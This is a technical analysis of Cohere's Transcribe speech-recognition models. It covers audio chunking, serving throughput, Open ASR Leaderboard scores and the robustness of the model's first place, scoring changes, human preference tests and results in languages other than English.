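The model transcribes clips of up to 35 seconds. For anything longer, the transformers library splits the recording first. The code, published by Hugging Face, works as follows:

1. It takes the next 35 seconds of the recording.
2. It divides the last five of those seconds into windows of a tenth of a second and calculates the loudness of each.
3. It cuts the recording at the start of the quietest window.
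4. It repeats the process from the cut until no more than 35 seconds remain.

A tenth of a second contains 1,600 measurements of air pressure, x₁ to x₁₆₀₀, and the loudness is their root mean square:

E = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₆₀₀²) / 1,600)

The software splits an 80-second recording, for example, into three pieces. It looks for the quietest point between 30 and 35 seconds and might cut at 32.4. It then looks between 62.4 and 67.4 seconds and might cut at 64.1, leaving 15.9 seconds for the third piece. The model transcribes each piece independently, and the software joins the texts in order, with a space between them in languages that use spaces. An hour-long recording becomes between 103 and 120 pieces.

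Neighbouring pieces of a recording share no sound, although Speech Technology describes them as overlapping. The code has a setting with "overlap" in its name, but a comment by the programmers explains that it only sets how far back to search for a quiet point.

Errors can occur where the pieces join, because the quietest tenth of a second is not always a pause between words. Consonants such as "p" and "t" begin with a brief, almost silent closure of the mouth, so if someone talks for five seconds without pausing, the cut may fall inside a word like "September", leaving neither piece with the whole word. Loud background noise adds to the problem by filling the pauses, which makes them harder to tell from quiet speech.

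Splitting a recording can also introduce false punctuation. A developer asked Cohere about this on Hugging Face, in *Can Cohere somehow handle punctuation and capitalization on chunk boundaries?* In the developer's example, "Best of them come from the UK" became "Best of them. Come from the UK." The developer had split the audio with a separate voice activity detection (VAD) program, which finds the stretches that contain speech. Neither requiring longer silences before a cut nor adding extra sound around each piece helped. The built-in splitter can cause the same error, because it also cuts mid-sentence and gives the model no text from the previous piece. Normalised WER does not count this error.

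The model also loses context that would help it recognize names. If a speaker says "nurse Okafor" clearly in the first minute and mumbles "Okafor" in the fortieth, the model can't use the first mention to recognize the second, and it may spell the name differently.

Overlapping the pieces would protect words at the cuts, but the software would have to find and remove the duplicated words. uv-scripts warns of minor duplication at the joins in its experimental version for the vLLM server software.

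Each piece's transcript also has a length limit. Cohere's sample code allows 256 tokens, which is ample for ordinary English at about 120 tokens per 35 seconds. parakeet-rs, a library for running speech models in the Rust programming language, allows 512 tokens by default, which its developers describe as enough for about 40 seconds. A transcript that reaches the limit stops before the end of the piece, so very fast speech, or languages that need more tokens per word, may need a higher limit than Cohere's, up to the model's maximum of 1,024.

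### Accuracy on long recordings

The leaderboard ranks long English recordings separately, using four test sets:

- Earnings21, with 39 hours of company earnings calls
- Earnings22, with 119 hours of similar calls
- TED-LIUM v3, with 3 hours of TED talks
- CORAAL, with 159 hours of interviews with African American speakers from several regions, which linguists recorded to study dialect

Transcribe had an average word error rate of 9.73 percent at an RTFx of 418. It ranked first among the open models that Srivastav and colleagues list, but behind four commercial services.

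| System | RTFx | WER, long recordings | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | not given | 7.32% | commercial |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | not given | 8.34% | commercial |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | not given | 8.80% | commercial |
| RevAI Fusion | not given | 9.54% | commercial |
| Cohere Transcribe | 418 | 9.73% | open weights |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 1,000 | 10.7% | open weights |
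| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 148 | 11.0% | open weights |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 16.1 | 11.2% | open weights |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 68.6 | 11.2% | open weights |

The gap between 9.73 percent for long recordings and 5.42 percent for short clips does not measure how much splitting hurts accuracy, because the short-clip average includes audiobooks and other easy material, while most of the long recordings are spontaneous speech. A direct test would compare transcripts of the same recordings when cut carefully by hand and when cut automatically, but the leaderboard does not include one.

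The four services that beat Transcribe on long recordings all made more errors than it did on short clips. ElevenLabs' error rate on long recordings is 2.41 percentage points lower than Transcribe's, or about 217 fewer errors in an hour of speech at 150 words a minute. Srivastav and colleagues do not know why commercial services do better on long recordings. They suggest that the companies may have trained their models further on particular kinds of speech, and that how recordings are split, how much context is used and how repetitions and false starts are handled may also matter. Any of the last three could reduce the accuracy of Transcribe, which processes each piece of a recording separately.

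Transcribe keeps most of its speed on long recordings. Its RTFx is 20 percent lower than on short clips, while Whisper Large v3's is 53 percent lower and Canary Qwen's falls from 418 to 16. Transcribe probably keeps its speed because splitting turns one long file into a batch of clips of nearly equal length, which the processor can handle together. Canary Qwen is almost as fast as Transcribe on short clips, but it takes nearly four minutes to process an hour-long recording that Transcribe finishes in nine seconds.

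### Serving many users at once

A company that offers transcription to its staff receives clips of many lengths at once. vLLM already combined text requests well, but it padded every audio clip to a fixed length before the encoder processed it. If clips of 4, 8 and 12 seconds arrived together and the fixed length was 35 seconds, the encoder would process 105 seconds of input for 24 seconds of audio.

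| Method | Audio to process | Share that is padding |
|---|---|---|
| Pad every clip to 35 seconds | 105 s | 77% |
| Pad every clip to the longest in the batch | 36 s | 33% |
| Pack the clips end to end | 24 s | 0% |

Cohere changed vLLM in three ways. First, the scheduler, which decides what the processor works on next, can now run encoder requests of different lengths at the same time. Second, the encoder uses as little padding as possible, and the published vLLM code pads each batch only to its longest clip. Third, vLLM packs the encoder's output before the decoder uses it, so the decoder in the example receives 300 frames instead of 450. It also records where each clip begins and ends so the decoder doesn't mix up speakers from different clips.

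Cohere reports that these changes together as much as doubled throughput, but it does not say what mixture of clips it tested, and the benefit depends on that mixture. The old method would have wasted a lot of computation on batches that mixed short voice commands with longer clips. It would have wasted less on the pieces of a long recording, because nearly all of them last between 30 and 35 seconds, and padding those to 35 wastes at most a seventh of the computation.

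In the radio drama test, uv-scripts measured an RTFx of 214 with vLLM, a third higher than with transformers on the same type of card. The test didn't compare vLLM before and after Cohere's changes, so it doesn't confirm or refute the twofold gain.

High throughput does not guarantee a short wait, because a server can process more audio per second by making each user wait for a larger batch. The Cohere Transcribe guide in vLLM's documentation therefore recommends testing with typical recordings, measuring both total throughput and the time until each result arrives, and noting the length of the recordings and the number of simultaneous requests.

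### Transcribe 2 and Nano

Cohere's speed figures for the December models are much higher. GeekRadar's *Cohere’s Transcribe 2 Nano keeps word timestamps* (2026) lists about 3,970 for Transcribe 2 and 6,115 for Nano, with word timestamps switched on. Cohere measured these on a server graphics processor with 128 long recordings in parallel, while the leaderboard test used 64 short clips. Because the tests differ, dividing 3,970 by the March model's 525 could overstate or understate the improvement.

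A batch of 128 hour-long recordings would take 116 seconds with Transcribe 2 and 75 seconds with Nano. That averages less than a second per recording, but a user may have to wait for the whole batch to finish before getting a single transcript. Nano is only about 1.5 times as fast, although it has less than a quarter of the parameters. This may be partly because loading audio and computing spectrograms take the same time for both models.

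Nano's main advantage is its small download, which is 930 megabytes, compared with 4.3 gigabytes for the larger of Cohere's two new models. This makes it easier to fit on a phone, and Cohere recommends it for such devices.

Neither model can transcribe speech continuously as it arrives. The software developer Simon Willison worked around this with a small web app that runs Transcribe 2 on a MacBook. The app splits the audio at pauses and, while someone is still speaking, repeatedly transcribes the growing segment. The speaker sees text almost live, but because the computer processes the same speech many times, the model has to run much faster than real time.

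## The first place on the Open ASR Leaderboard

Cohere's main evidence of Transcribe's accuracy is the Open ASR Leaderboard, where the model took first place on 26 March 2026. The leaderboard opened in September 2023 and had received more than 710,000 visits by May 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026).

Hugging Face runs the leaderboard with outside help. Three of Srivastav's eight co-authors work at NVIDIA, which had 18 of the 86 models on the list in March, more than any other organisation. That is a conflict of interest, but it can't have helped Cohere, whose model ranked above all 18 of NVIDIA's.

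### How a model gets a score

A developer enters a model by opening a pull request, which is a proposed change to the leaderboard's public code. The request contains a script that runs the model on one test set, a second script that repeats this for every set, and the developer's own scores. Hugging Face staff rerun the scripts before they update the ranking. Srivastav and colleagues report that staff had accepted 29 of these requests by 27 March 2026, which added 56 models. Developers can also publish scores without waiting for this check, but Hugging Face shows those in a separate list labeled unverified. Transcribe's 5.42 percent is in the verified ranking.

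For a commercial service, the script sends the audio to the company's servers. Hugging Face can score the transcripts that come back, but it can't inspect the model that produced them.

Rerunning the scripts confirms that a model produces the transcripts behind its score, but not whether the developer trained it on the test recordings. Srivastav and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out. They rely on two partial safeguards. The leaderboard uses several test sets, so a suspiciously good score on one of them stands out. Each track also includes at least one set whose licence forbids commercial use, which should discourage companies from training on it. In the main English track that set is TED-LIUM, where Transcribe's error rate of 2.49 percent is the third lowest of the nine models that Cohere compared. If Cohere respected the licence, Transcribe achieved that score without being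 trained on TED-LIUM.

Every model's output goes through the same Whisper-style normalisation, and the plain average of the error rates on the separate sets decides the ranking.

### The eight English test sets

| Test set | Recordings | Hours | Fillers or repetitions in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | meetings | 9 | yes |
| Earnings22 | company earnings calls | 5 | yes |
| GigaSpeech | audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos | 40 | yes |
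| LibriSpeech clean | audiobooks | 5.4 | no |
| LibriSpeech other | noisier audiobooks | 5.1 | no |
| SPGISpeech | financial meetings | 100 | no |
| TED-LIUM v3 | TED talks | 3 | yes |
| VoxPopuli | speeches in the European Parliament | 5 | no |

The recordings come to 172.5 hours. Of the 119 hours in Earnings22, the main English track uses only five.

Because each set counts equally, an hour of TED talks affects the average 33 times as much as an hour of SPGISpeech. If the sets were weighted by length, Transcribe's average would be about 5.0 percent and that of Zoom Scribe v1, a commercial model from the video-call company Zoom, about 4.3. Transcribe would then rank sixth of the nine models in Cohere's table. Weighting by length wouldn't be fairer, though, because SPGISpeech would supply 58 percent of the result and the leaderboard would mostly measure how well models transcribe financial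 meetings. Equal weights at least prevent one large set from dominating the average.

Weighting the test sets equally still favours some kinds of speech. Audiobooks make up two of the eight sets and part of a third, and calls and meetings about company finances make up another two. No set is dedicated to ordinary conversation between friends, phone calls to a help desk or doctors' dictation.

### The scores of 26 March 2026

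Cohere published the scores for each set on release day. All figures are word error rates in percent, and LS stands for LibriSpeech.

| Test set | Cohere Transcribe | Zoom Scribe v1 | IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | OpenAI Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | 8.15 | 10.03 | 8.44 | 10.19 | 10.56 | 11.86 | 15.95 |
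| Earnings22 | 10.84 | 9.53 | 8.48 | 10.45 | 10.25 | 9.43 | 11.29 |
| GigaSpeech | 9.33 | 9.61 | 10.14 | 9.43 | 8.74 | 9.11 | 10.02 |
| LS clean | 1.25 | 1.63 | 1.42 | 1.61 | 1.63 | 1.54 | 2.01 |
| LS other | 2.37 | 2.81 | 2.85 | 3.10 | 3.40 | 2.83 | 3.91 |
| SPGISpeech | 3.08 | 1.59 | 3.89 | 1.90 | 2.84 | 2.68 | 2.94 |
| TED-LIUM | 2.49 | 3.22 | 3.10 | 2.71 | 2.28 | 2.37 | 3.86 |
| VoxPopuli | 5.87 | 5.37 | 5.84 | 5.66 | 6.35 | 6.80 | 9.54 |
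| Average | 5.42 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.63 | 5.76 | 5.83 | 7.44 |

Cohere's table also has two models with higher averages, Kyutai STT 2.6B at 6.40 percent and Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime at 7.68.

Transcribe's average checks out. With its eight scores in order from lowest to highest:

(1.25 + 2.37 + 2.49 + 3.08 + 5.87 + 8.15 + 9.33 + 10.84) / 8 = 43.38 / 8 = 5.42

Transcribe has the lowest error rate of the nine models on the meetings and on both sets of audiobooks. It is third on GigaSpeech and TED-LIUM and fourth on VoxPopuli. It is weakest on financial speech, which is a drawback for Cohere because banks are among its main customers. It is sixth on Earnings22 and eighth on SPGISpeech, where even Whisper, a much older model, makes slightly fewer errors.

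Zoom Scribe v1 is second by 0.05 percentage points, or about five more errors in an hour of speech at 150 words a minute. The two products are otherwise hard to compare, because Zoom's handles only English and can't be downloaded. The next-best open model is IBM's Granite, 0.10 points behind Transcribe.

### How firm the lead is

Cohere described the model as "state-of-the-art". Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that readers take this phrase to mean not only the best average but also a sizeable improvement that appears on most of the tests and survives small changes in the choice of tests. Oh proposes a simple check for each of these three expectations. Oh did not test Transcribe, because the paper's data end in December 2025, before the model existed. The results below apply the paper's formulas to the scores in Cohere's table.

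All three checks start from the difference on each set, δ, which is the rival's error rate minus Transcribe's. A positive δ means that Transcribe did better. Against Zoom, the differences are:

| AMI | Earnings22 | GigaSpeech | LS clean | LS other | SPGISpeech | TED-LIUM | VoxPopuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.88 | −1.31 | +0.28 | +0.38 | +0.44 | −1.49 | +0.73 | −0.50 |

The effect size compares the average difference with how much the differences vary from set to set:

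d = mean of δ / standard deviation of δ

The mean here is 0.05 and the standard deviation 1.11, so d is about 0.05. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and Oh treats anything up to 0.2 as negligible. Transcribe and Zoom have clear strengths on different recordings, and these almost cancel out in the average.

The win rate is the share of sets on which the overall leader comes first. Transcribe wins five of eight, or 62.5 percent, just above Oh's threshold of 60 percent. That threshold is lenient; earlier work cited in the paper recommended 75 percent before calling one method superior to another.

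The last check, the breakdown point, is the smallest number of sets one would have to remove to change the order of the two models. Oh calls a lead fragile if removing a fifth of the sets or fewer is enough, which with eight sets means removing just one. Without AMI, Zoom leads, 4.82 percent to 5.03 percent.

Against the other models in the table, the results are mixed:

| Rival | Gap in average WER | Effect size | Sets won by Transcribe | Removals needed to reverse the order |
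|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 of 8 | 1 |
| IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | 0.10 | 0.09 | 6 of 8 | 1 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 0.21 | 0.22 | 5 of 8 | 1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4 of 8 | 2 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 4 of 8 | 1 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 2.02 | 0.78 | 7 of 8 | 7 |

Transcribe's lead over each of its five closest rivals fails at least one of the three checks. Its lead over Whisper passes all three easily. ElevenLabs trails Transcribe by more on average than Qwen3-ASR does, but the effect size is smaller because most of the gap comes from one dataset, AMI.

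This fragility is common. Oh ran the checks on up to 20 leading models from each of ten leaderboards, in fields that included language, images and audio, and more than half of the comparisons failed at least one check. In one language test that Oh examined more closely, failures were most frequent among the top ten models, whose scores are close together. The small number of test sets does not explain the problem, because the failure rate in that test was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

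Removing each set in turn shows how much first place depended on the mixture:

| Set removed | Transcribe | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.42 | 5.47 (Zoom) |
| AMI | 5.03 | 4.82 (Zoom) |
| Earnings22 | 4.65 | 4.89 (Zoom) |
| GigaSpeech | 4.86 | 4.86 (Granite) |
| LibriSpeech clean | 6.02 | 6.02 (Zoom) |
| LibriSpeech other | 5.86 | 5.85 (Zoom) |
| SPGISpeech | 5.76 | 5.75 (Granite) |
| TED-LIUM | 5.84 | 5.80 (Zoom) |
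| VoxPopuli | 5.36 | 5.47 (Granite) |

Transcribe keeps a clear lead if Earnings22 or VoxPopuli is left out of the average, but clearly loses first place without AMI or TED-LIUM. If any of the other four test sets is left out, the gap is too small to be sure which model leads, because the published scores are rounded. Leaving out AMI changes Transcribe's rank the most. ElevenLabs and Canary Qwen also move ahead, and Transcribe drops to fourth of the nine models in Cohere's table. It might drop further among all 86 models, because the table omits some strong ones, such as IBM's older Granite Speech 3.3 8B, which averaged 5.76 percent.

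Transcribe's sole first place depends on how the leaderboard counts LibriSpeech. The leaderboard treats the clean and noisier halves of LibriSpeech as two sets. If Hugging Face had averaged them into one, Transcribe and Zoom would have tied at 5.94 percent. But merging the two financial sets in the same way would have widened Transcribe's lead over Zoom to 0.26 points.

Chance also matters, because a different sample of recordings from the same sources would give slightly different scores. A rough estimate treats every word as an independent trial:

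standard error of the average = (1/8) × √( Σ p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is a model's error rate on a set, n is the number of words in that set, and the sum runs over the eight sets. At 150 words a minute, the result is about 0.03 points for each model and 0.04 for the difference between them. Two equally good models would then differ by 0.05 points or more about a quarter of the time. This estimate is crude because errors cluster in difficult recordings, which makes the true uncertainty larger, and both models tend to get the same words wrong, which makes it smaller. Either way, 0.05 points is too little to establish that Transcribe is more accurate than Zoom's model.

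### The case for counting the meetings

AMI contains the only meeting recordings in the test, so removing it drops the set closest to one of Cohere's main intended uses. Cao named meeting notes as a target, and daily.dev's summary of the announcement lists meeting transcription among the uses Cohere designed the model for. A customer who wants to transcribe meetings has no reason to exclude AMI.

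Transcribe's lead on those recordings is large. It makes 1.88 fewer errors per hundred words than Zoom's model, or about 170 fewer in an hour of talk. Over the same hour, it makes about 330 fewer than ElevenLabs and 700 fewer than Whisper. Chance can't plausibly explain these gaps, since the lead over Zoom on AMI is 13 times its standard error by the same rough method as before.

Granite is the exception, with an error rate of 8.44 percent on AMI. Transcribe makes only about 26 fewer errors an hour than Granite on that test, while Granite makes about 210 fewer on earnings calls. Based on the March scores, a company whose meetings are largely about financial results has no clear reason to prefer Transcribe.

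Part of the advantage on AMI may also come from transcription style. The AMI references keep repetitions and false starts, and the leaderboard's normalisation removes fillers such as "um" but not repeated words. If a speaker says "we we should move the the deadline", a model that writes "we should move the deadline" omits two of the seven words in a verbatim reference and has a word error rate of 29 percent. With a tidy five-word reference, as in SPGISpeech, a model that wrote down every word would have two insertions and an error rate of 40 percent.

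The scores may reflect such an effect. Transcribe and Granite have the lowest error rates of the nine models on AMI and the highest on SPGISpeech, as one would expect if both transcribe repetitions more faithfully than the other models. Earnings22 doesn't fit the pattern, since its references are also verbatim and Transcribe does only moderately well there. To the extent that transcription style explains the lead on AMI, that lead matters much more to someone who needs a record of exactly what people said than to someone who wants readable notes.

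AMI is also a single collection of nine hours. Its result is better evidence that Transcribe is good at meetings than the overall average is that Transcribe is the best model for English. Anyone choosing a model for a particular job can sort the leaderboard by the most relevant set instead of the average.

### Who has passed it since

The top of the leaderboard changes often. In November 2025, Srivastav and colleagues named Canary Qwen, Granite Speech 3.3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal as the most accurate models for English. Granite 4.0 1B Speech then held first place for a time, according to IBM's *Granite 4.0 1B Speech*. The leading models' average word error rate fell only slightly over these months. Canary Qwen's 5.63 percent in the March table is 0.21 points higher than Transcribe's rate.

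Transcribe held first place for six weeks at most. In spring 2026 IBM released another model, Granite Speech 4.1 2B. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* gives its average as 5.33 percent and places it "among the top models" on the leaderboard. IBM's model description, *granite-speech-4.1-2b*, dates its leaderboard comparison to April. By 7 May, the independent tracker Codesota listed the new Granite first in its *STT leaderboard* (2026).

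Granite led Transcribe by 0.09 points, or about eight errors per hour of speech. That is nearly twice Transcribe's lead over Zoom, but still small enough that different test sets could plausibly reverse it.

Cohere's new models overtook its March model in December. Cohere says that Transcribe 2 is the most accurate open-weight model on the leaderboard, and Faisal puts it third overall, behind two commercial services. Nano, the smaller of the new models, also has a lower average word error rate than the March model, so at least four systems were ahead of the March model by then. Faisal does not name the two services, so it is unclear whether they are new entrants or older systems that moved up when the scoring changed.

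### From 5.42 to 6.26 percent

The scoring must have changed, because the March model's average word error rate rose. The weights that anyone could download under the same name in March averaged 5.42 percent, but in December Cohere gave the model's average as 6.26 percent. GeekRadar describes the new figure as an average over seven public English test sets from Cohere's own evaluation, while Faisal presents it as a leaderboard score. Both may be right if Cohere ran the leaderboard's public sets itself, as developers do when they submit a model.

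Dropping one of the original eight sets cannot by itself explain Transcribe's average of 6.26 percent on the current seven, provided the sets still count equally. Removing LibriSpeech clean, the easiest set, would raise the March average the most, but only to 6.02 percent. So either the seven include at least one set that was not in the March average, or the March model now scores worse on some of the old ones.

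The change came after the first week of May. On 6 May Hugging Face said it was adding private datasets, but that the default average would still cover only public ones. On 7 May Codesota still described an average over eight datasets.

New test sets are the most likely explanation. Hugging Face added several kinds of speech during the year, including the accents announced in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026). On 2 December, five days before Cohere published the new figure, it added 300 clips of people reading out or discussing workplace material full of file paths, phone numbers and commands. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports word error rates near 10 percent on these clips for both Whisper Large v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3.

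A set that hard could easily raise the average, but many combinations of sets would give exactly 6.26. For example, Cohere could have dropped AMI and LibriSpeech clean and added a set with a score of 9.8 percent, or dropped both halves of LibriSpeech and added a set with a score of 4.1 percent. Zhong and Bezzam don't say whether Voice Code Bench counts towards the average, and GeekRadar doesn't name Cohere's seven sets, so the cause remains unknown.

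Voice Code Bench also measures the share of 1,482 marked values that a reader could recover exactly from the transcript. A language model does the scoring and accepts commands that are either written in symbols or clearly spelled out. Whisper preserved 87.3 percent of the values and Parakeet 78.8 percent, although their word error rates were nearly equal. Zhong and Bezzam give no result for Transcribe.

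Corrected reference transcripts are a less likely cause. The VoxPopuli references contain many mistakes, which affect about 3 percent of the words, as Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird estimate in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*. Some models reproduced the faulty text in 18 to 30 percent of the cases. If a model did so in 30 percent of the cases and transcribed the other affected words correctly, those correct words would add 2.1 points to its error rate under the old references. With corrected references, only the mistakes it reproduced would count, adding 0.9 points. Its error rate on VoxPopuli would fall by 1.2 points, which would lower the average.

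A change in the normalisation rules could raise error rates. If the leaderboard stopped removing fillers, a model that leaves out "um" would do worse on recordings with verbatim references. Cohere may also have used different settings when it ran the model again. Since May, visitors have been able to choose which datasets count towards the average and ranking, so two people can quote different averages for the same model on the same day.

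Because of the change, the March model's original 5.42 percent is not comparable with a score from December. Nano's 5.22 percent is a 17 percent reduction in errors from the 6.26 percent that the March model scored on the same seven sets, whereas a comparison with 5.42 would give only 4 percent. Comparing 6.26 with the March scores would also be misleading, because it would put Transcribe behind Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2, which Transcribe beat by a wide margin in March, when Parakeet had 6.05 percent. Nor does Nano's 5.22 show that it is more accurate than Granite Speech 4.1 2B with 5.33, since IBM published that figure in the spring, when the average still covered the original eight sets.

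## Human preference tests and languages other than English

Cohere also had trained annotators compare Transcribe's transcript of a real-world recording with a rival model's and choose the one they preferred. It asked them to look above all for preserved meaning, but also for correct names, verbatim wording, suitable formatting and the absence of invented text. Press coverage of the release put Transcribe's average win rate at 61 percent, where 50 percent would mean that annotators liked it and its rivals equally.

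A human preference test can catch errors that barely affect the word error rate (WER). Wiro, an AI software vendor, ran five short clips through Transcribe, and in one the model dropped the decimal point in "3.14", an error that could put a wrong number in an engineer's notes. Annotators can also mark a transcript down for misplaced full stops, which normalised WER doesn't count.

Human raters can prefer a fluent sentence with a plausible wrong word to a clumsy but accurate one, especially if they do not replay the audio. Two of Cohere's criteria, verbatim wording and usability, can also conflict, because a verbatim transcript includes every false start and many readers find a tidied one more usable.

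Cohere has not published the number of comparisons, so the precision of the 61 percent figure is unknown. With 100 comparisons, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 51 to 71 percent, so the true advantage could be almost nothing. With 1,000, it would run from about 58 to 64 percent. Cohere also does not explain how it counted ties. If a tie counts as half a win, 61 percent could mean 40 wins, 42 ties and 18 losses in every 100 comparisons.

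The choice of recordings matters at least as much. Cohere does not say where the audio came from, who selected it or whether the annotators knew which model had produced which transcript. It also does not report how often they agreed with each other. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, annotators were unanimous only about half the time. Cohere argues that its human results match its error rates, which suggests that the model's gains carry over to practical use. This is plausible, but nobody outside the company can check it.

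### German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese

Cohere ran similar comparisons in some other languages, this time only against open-source models, and reports strong results overall. According to press reports, Transcribe fell behind a rival in Portuguese, German and Spanish.

The Open ASR Leaderboard has a separate multilingual track for five languages. Transcribe averaged a WER of 3.83 percent on it in March, which ranked fourth overall and second among open models. Srivastav and colleagues list 13 systems, and the last column of the table below gives Transcribe's place among them.

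| Language | Cohere Transcribe | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | Voxtral Small 24B | Whisper Large v3 | Transcribe's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.84 | 2.27 | 3.01 | 4.26 | 5th |
| French | 4.05 | 3.28 | 4.13 | 6.36 | 3rd |
| Italian | 3.44 | 2.58 | 3.91 | 4.69 | 2nd |
| Spanish | 2.81 | 2.33 | 3.04 | 3.65 | 4th |
| Portuguese | 5.60 | 2.83 | 4.40 | 4.96 | 8th |
| Average | 3.83 | 2.67 | 3.70 | 4.81 | 4th |

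Voxtral Small, from the French company Mistral AI, is the only open model ahead of Transcribe on average. It has 12 times as many parameters, and Transcribe is almost 12 times as fast, with an RTFx of 491 against 42. Transcribe makes slightly fewer errors than Voxtral in French, Italian and Spanish. Its average is worse because of German and Portuguese, and in Portuguese it makes 13 percent more errors than even Whisper.

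The leaderboard lists Transcribe's average as 3.83, but the plain mean of its five scores is 3.95. Several other models' listed averages also differ slightly from the plain mean, so the leaderboard probably doesn't weight the five languages equally. Transcribe would be fourth by either average.

The error rates agree with the annotators' preferences for German and Portuguese, but not for Spanish, where Transcribe has the lowest error rate of all the open models in the list. One possible reason is that the leaderboard's multilingual recordings are all of people reading prepared text, such as Wikipedia sentences and audiobooks, while Cohere's annotators judged real-world audio. A model can transcribe Spanish well when it is read aloud and less well in conversation. Punctuation and formatting may also have counted against Transcribe.

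These figures are poor evidence of how well Transcribe handles meetings in any of the five languages. The leaderboard's audiobooks come from Multilingual LibriSpeech, which Cohere cites as an example of its training data. The German test has no audiobooks, so Transcribe could not have gained any advantage from that training there. This may contribute to its lower place in German, but it cannot explain its result in Portuguese, where the test includes audiobooks.

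Transcribe 2 has largely closed the gap in German. Cohere gives its German WER on the leaderboard as 2.07 percent, about half of Whisper's 4.02 percent. In March, Transcribe's German error rate was only a tenth lower than Whisper's. In December, Transcribe 2 averaged 2.55 percent across six European languages, slightly worse than the 2.45 percent of ElevenLabs' newer Scribe v3. Neither average is directly comparable with those from March, because a language has been added.

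### The full set of 14 languages

Cohere published its own averages for the languages that the leaderboard does not cover. For each language, it combined up to four public test sets: FLEURS (Wikipedia sentences read aloud), Common Voice (recordings by volunteers), Multilingual LibriSpeech, and WenetSpeech (Mandarin only). Not every set exists for every language. Greek, for example, has no Multilingual LibriSpeech recordings, so its average is based on different material from the French one, and comparing the two would not show which language the model transcribes better.

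Cohere says that on these tests Transcribe matches or beats the best open-source model in each of the 13 languages other than English. The leaderboard results for German and Portuguese don't support a claim that broad, and neither do Handy's measurements of a compressed version of the March model in all 14 languages.

| Language | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 3.24% | 2.86–3.61 |
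| Spanish | 3.97% | 3.56–4.39 |
| German | 5.06% | 4.53–5.65 |
| English | 5.08% | 4.56–5.59 |
| Portuguese | 5.18% | 4.71–5.66 |
| French | 5.23% | 4.72–5.77 |
| Polish | 6.15% | 5.51–6.85 |
| Dutch | 7.16% | 6.15–8.15 |
| Vietnamese | 7.39% | 6.80–7.98 |
| Greek | 8.96% | 8.23–9.73 |
| Arabic | 13.60% | 12.12–15.16 |
| Japanese (CER) | 5.13% | 4.48–5.84 |
| Korean (CER) | 6.57% | 5.50–7.65 |
| Mandarin (CER) | 11.18% | 10.19–12.21 |

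Transcribe was the best model in one of the 14 languages and statistically tied with the leader in two more. In Japanese it made 2.2 times as many errors as the best model, and in Mandarin 1.6 times as many. Handy's comparison includes models released after March, so it does not directly refute what Cohere said on release day. But Whisper Large v3, an older model, also beat Transcribe in 10 of the 14 languages. Transcribe therefore beat Whisper in at most four languages in Handy's comparison, but in five on the leaderboard, counting English. So in at least one language, the order of the two models depends on who tests them and with which recordings.

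The last three rows use the character error rate (CER), so they can't be ranked against the others. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026), a comparison of multilingual models, uses CER for every language because what counts as a word differs among the 11 writing systems in its test. In *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026), one set of Mandarin transcripts has a CER of 29.6 percent and a word error rate of 40 percent after a program divides the text into words.

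Averaging the two measures can therefore rank models arbitrarily. Suppose model A has a WER of 5.0 percent in French and a CER of 9.0 percent in Mandarin, while model B has 6.5 and 7.7 percent. A has the lower average, 7.0 percent to B's 7.1. If Mandarin were scored by WER instead, and both scores rose by the same ratio as in the example above, A would have about 12.2 percent in Mandarin and B about 10.4. B would then have the lower average, 8.5 percent to A's 8.6, for the same transcripts.

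### One language at a time

Every request to the March model has to name the language, as in Cohere's sample code for its API (*Cohere Transcribe 03-2026*). This is no trouble for a law firm that works only in Dutch, but a help desk that takes calls in French and English has to sort the recordings first or run a separate program that identifies the language. Transcribe 2 makes this step unnecessary.

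Sorting doesn't help with code-switching, where one speaker mixes two languages. Other models already handle it fairly well. *CoSE-E* (2026) tested eight systems on business speech that mixed English with another language, without specifying the languages in advance. The March model could not run in that setup. Voxtral had a WER of 4.9 percent on Spanish-English speech and 8.1 percent on German-English speech. When a language model counted only errors that changed the meaning, the rates fell to 0.5 and 0.3 percent.

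In two examples that Cohere (2026) published with a later model, the March model made many errors on speech that mixed Arabic and English. In one, a speaker of Gulf Arabic asks how to submit a leave request and uses the English terms "annual leave" and "HRIS", an abbreviation for a personnel system. The March model made 21 errors in 51 words, a WER of 41.2 percent. It dropped "annual leave", spelled out "HRIS" in Arabic letters and skipped a six-word question about which menus to choose. In the other example, which had more English, the WER was 69 percent, and the model wrote "customer" partly in Arabic letters and partly in Latin ones.

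### Transcribe Arabic

Cohere released the later model, Transcribe Arabic, on 7 July 2026 under the same Apache 2.0 licence. It is a fine-tuned version of the March model, trained further on new recordings that cover Arabic dialects, professional vocabulary, speech that mixes Arabic with English, and varied acoustic conditions. Cohere does not say how many hours of recordings it used.

Human preference tests are more important for Arabic than for most languages. Modern Standard Arabic is the language of news and official documents, but people speak regional dialects that differ from it in vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar. The dialects have no standard spelling, so a correct transcript can differ from the reference.

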